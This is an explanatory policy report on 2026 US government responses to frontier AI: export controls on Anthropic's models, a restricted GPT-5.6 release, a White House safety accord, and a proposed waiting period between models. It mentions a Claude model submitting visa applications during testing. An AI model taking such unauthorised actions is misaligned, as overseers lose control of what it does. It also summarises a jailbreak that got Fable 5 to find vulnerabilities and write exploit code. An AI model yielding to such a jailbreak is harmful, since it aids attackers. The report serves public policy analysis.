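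Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if an export poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

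The department gives such notices privately, in what it calls "is-informed" letters. It has used them fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, usually naming particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter instead covered every foreign national.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, says two other parts of the order are new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer of Anthropic with employees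 in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that the order went beyond the statute.

### The evidence for the order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that foreign military intelligence might use the company's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. The government published neither the letter nor a technical assessment. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws.

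Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the exploit code.

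If those tests were sound, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign intelligence services, which could use Kimi instead. The jailbreak could still have been a sign that people would later get more dangerous help from Fable 5. But Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the safeguards used before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

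Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that lawmakers asked him whether a complaint from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. He replied that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and said CAISI makes such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said an is-informed letter did not require their review.

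### What let the models return

On 26 June the department allowed named US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which relies on an evaluation of "diversion risks" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July but was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

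Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. An older model answers the blocked requests, as with the biology filter. The new classifier also blocks more coding and debugging requests that are harmless, and Anthropic promised to reduce these errors.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

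Neither side published a test that Fable 5 had to pass, so another developer facing such an order could copy Anthropic's classifier and promises and still not know whether they would be enough. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked what criteria the department would use to lift the controls, who would decide, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

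Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two, because it was narrow and other models could do the same work. It might score higher on the third, since it apparently needed little more than a request to fix some code. With such a scale, a company and the government could argue over specific scores, though they would still have to decide how much risk to accept. If officials had published a score in June, outsiders could have compared it with Anthropic's tests.

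### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While the export controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 partners.

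OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including developers and businesses. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The model went on general sale on 9 July.

A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies and that any testing is voluntary.

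That is probably right legally, because nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau could restrict their models if they ignored the June order's voluntary route.

### The September accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, is a two-page document signed by Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

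1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else.

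The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Within two weeks, the administration's AI task force also told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models, after a Claude model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force could react to a new kind of incident much faster than California could. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and only the legislature can change that definition.

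The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company must now form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet.

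Companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the audits have no deadline. The standards are also internal, so two companies could set very different minimums and both comply. The accord still improves on SB 53 in one respect, since California does not make developers hire outside assessors. But California can fine a company that breaks its own published framework, while the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

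### Quick discretion or licensing without rules

The case for discretion is that nobody can write a rule in time for a danger they have not foreseen. If Fable 5 really had given foreign intelligence services a new way to attack hospitals or power stations, a statute passed eight months later would have come too late. Commerce used its existing powers, and Mayer Brown notes that this does not prevent it from writing more tailored controls later. Discretion also made the order easy to reverse, since officials needed only a letter to restore access once they were satisfied.

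One letter was enough to end access quickly, partly because the model weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. The same letter could not have recalled an open-weight model. The order was also imprecise. It was about foreigners, but it shut out American users too, including the cyber defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

Critics object less to the government having such power than to how it used it. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In 2026, companies had none of the protections that usually come with a licensing system:

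- **Published criteria.** The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.
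- **An appeal.** Anthropic could negotiate or sue, but a court case can easily take longer than the 18 days for which the controls applied. OpenAI had no order to challenge.
- **Consistency.** The department restricted Anthropic's models for an ability that, on Anthropic's evidence, other models already had. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which it had declared a supply-chain risk in February.

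The criticism comes from several political directions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, argued that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had not hired the experts they needed and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". In Congress, Democrat Gregory Meeks complained of policy made through private letters, and Republican Keith Self questioned whether lawmakers should fund more enforcement before scrutinising the bureau's policies.

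The administration denies that it licenses models. When Trump signed the June order, the White House said that it was not conducting oversight of AI models and that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Kessler expects the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models, but told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily improve national security.

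The two sides disagree partly because the administration describes what the law requires, while its critics describe what a company can safely refuse. The latter matters more to a developer deciding whether to launch. A temporary order could have been almost as fast and met much of the criticism if it had expired after, say, 30 days unless the department published its criteria and a summary of its evidence. The department lifted these controls within that time anyway.

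### Federal efforts to displace state law

The administration avoided binding federal rules and also tried to limit state rules. In December 2025, Trump directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would override state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

OpenAI proposed a different route on 2 June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main state laws, including SB 53 and those of New York and Illinois, into federal law before overriding the states. OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act.

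The order of those steps matters because developers would lose their legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework if Congress overrode the state laws and left only the accord. If Congress first copied the state laws into federal law, developers would keep that duty and have one set of definitions to follow. But Congress would then have to pass any later correction, such as a new compute threshold, unless the law let an agency make it.

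### Amodei's proposal to slow the next model

Testing and emergency orders are meant to put safeguards in place sooner. A government can also allow more time for safeguards by delaying the next model. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

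Amodei took up the idea in the autumn and outlined a federal law in November. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The government would be able to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

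The wait targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose a developer needs 90 days to test a new model and fit safeguards to it. Suppose also that the next model takes 120 days to build, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before.

| Next model | Days until it is ready, no wait | Days until it is ready, 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 120 | 195 |
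| Third | 60 | 135 |
| Fourth | 30 | 105 |
| Fifth | 15 | 90 |

Without a wait, the third model is ready before the developer has finished safeguards for the second, and the safeguards fall further behind from there. With a wait, they keep up until the fifth model. The sixth would take only 82.5 days, so a fixed wait delays the problem but does not solve it unless safety work also gets faster. The example also assumes that nobody works on the next model during the wait. In practice, staff could continue that work with help from older models, which would shorten the real delay.

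Two or three months is enough time to retrain a filter or, judging by Anthropic's recent results, to attack it with an automated red team. It is not enough for research like Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons. Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger", which could be as hard as defining Anthropic's AI research threshold.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that protect its position, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic, so a law without a size threshold could shut out competitors. The waiting period is harder to explain this way. A waiting period only for models well beyond the current frontier would hold back the leaders and give everyone else time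 to catch up, though one that applied to every company's next model could help the leaders keep their lead.

Amodei has some support from competitors, since OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk all backed the call for a slowdown in September. The companies closest to the technology may be worried by it, or they may all want a break from expensive competition. None of them can safely slow down for long while the others continue, which is the argument for requiring the wait by law.

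A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei therefore wants Washington to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. He opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The controls are meant to preserve a large enough American lead that the US could slow down to work on safety without losing it. A larger lead would allow a longer delay, but China might be less willing to cooperate on safety with a government that is trying to hold it back.
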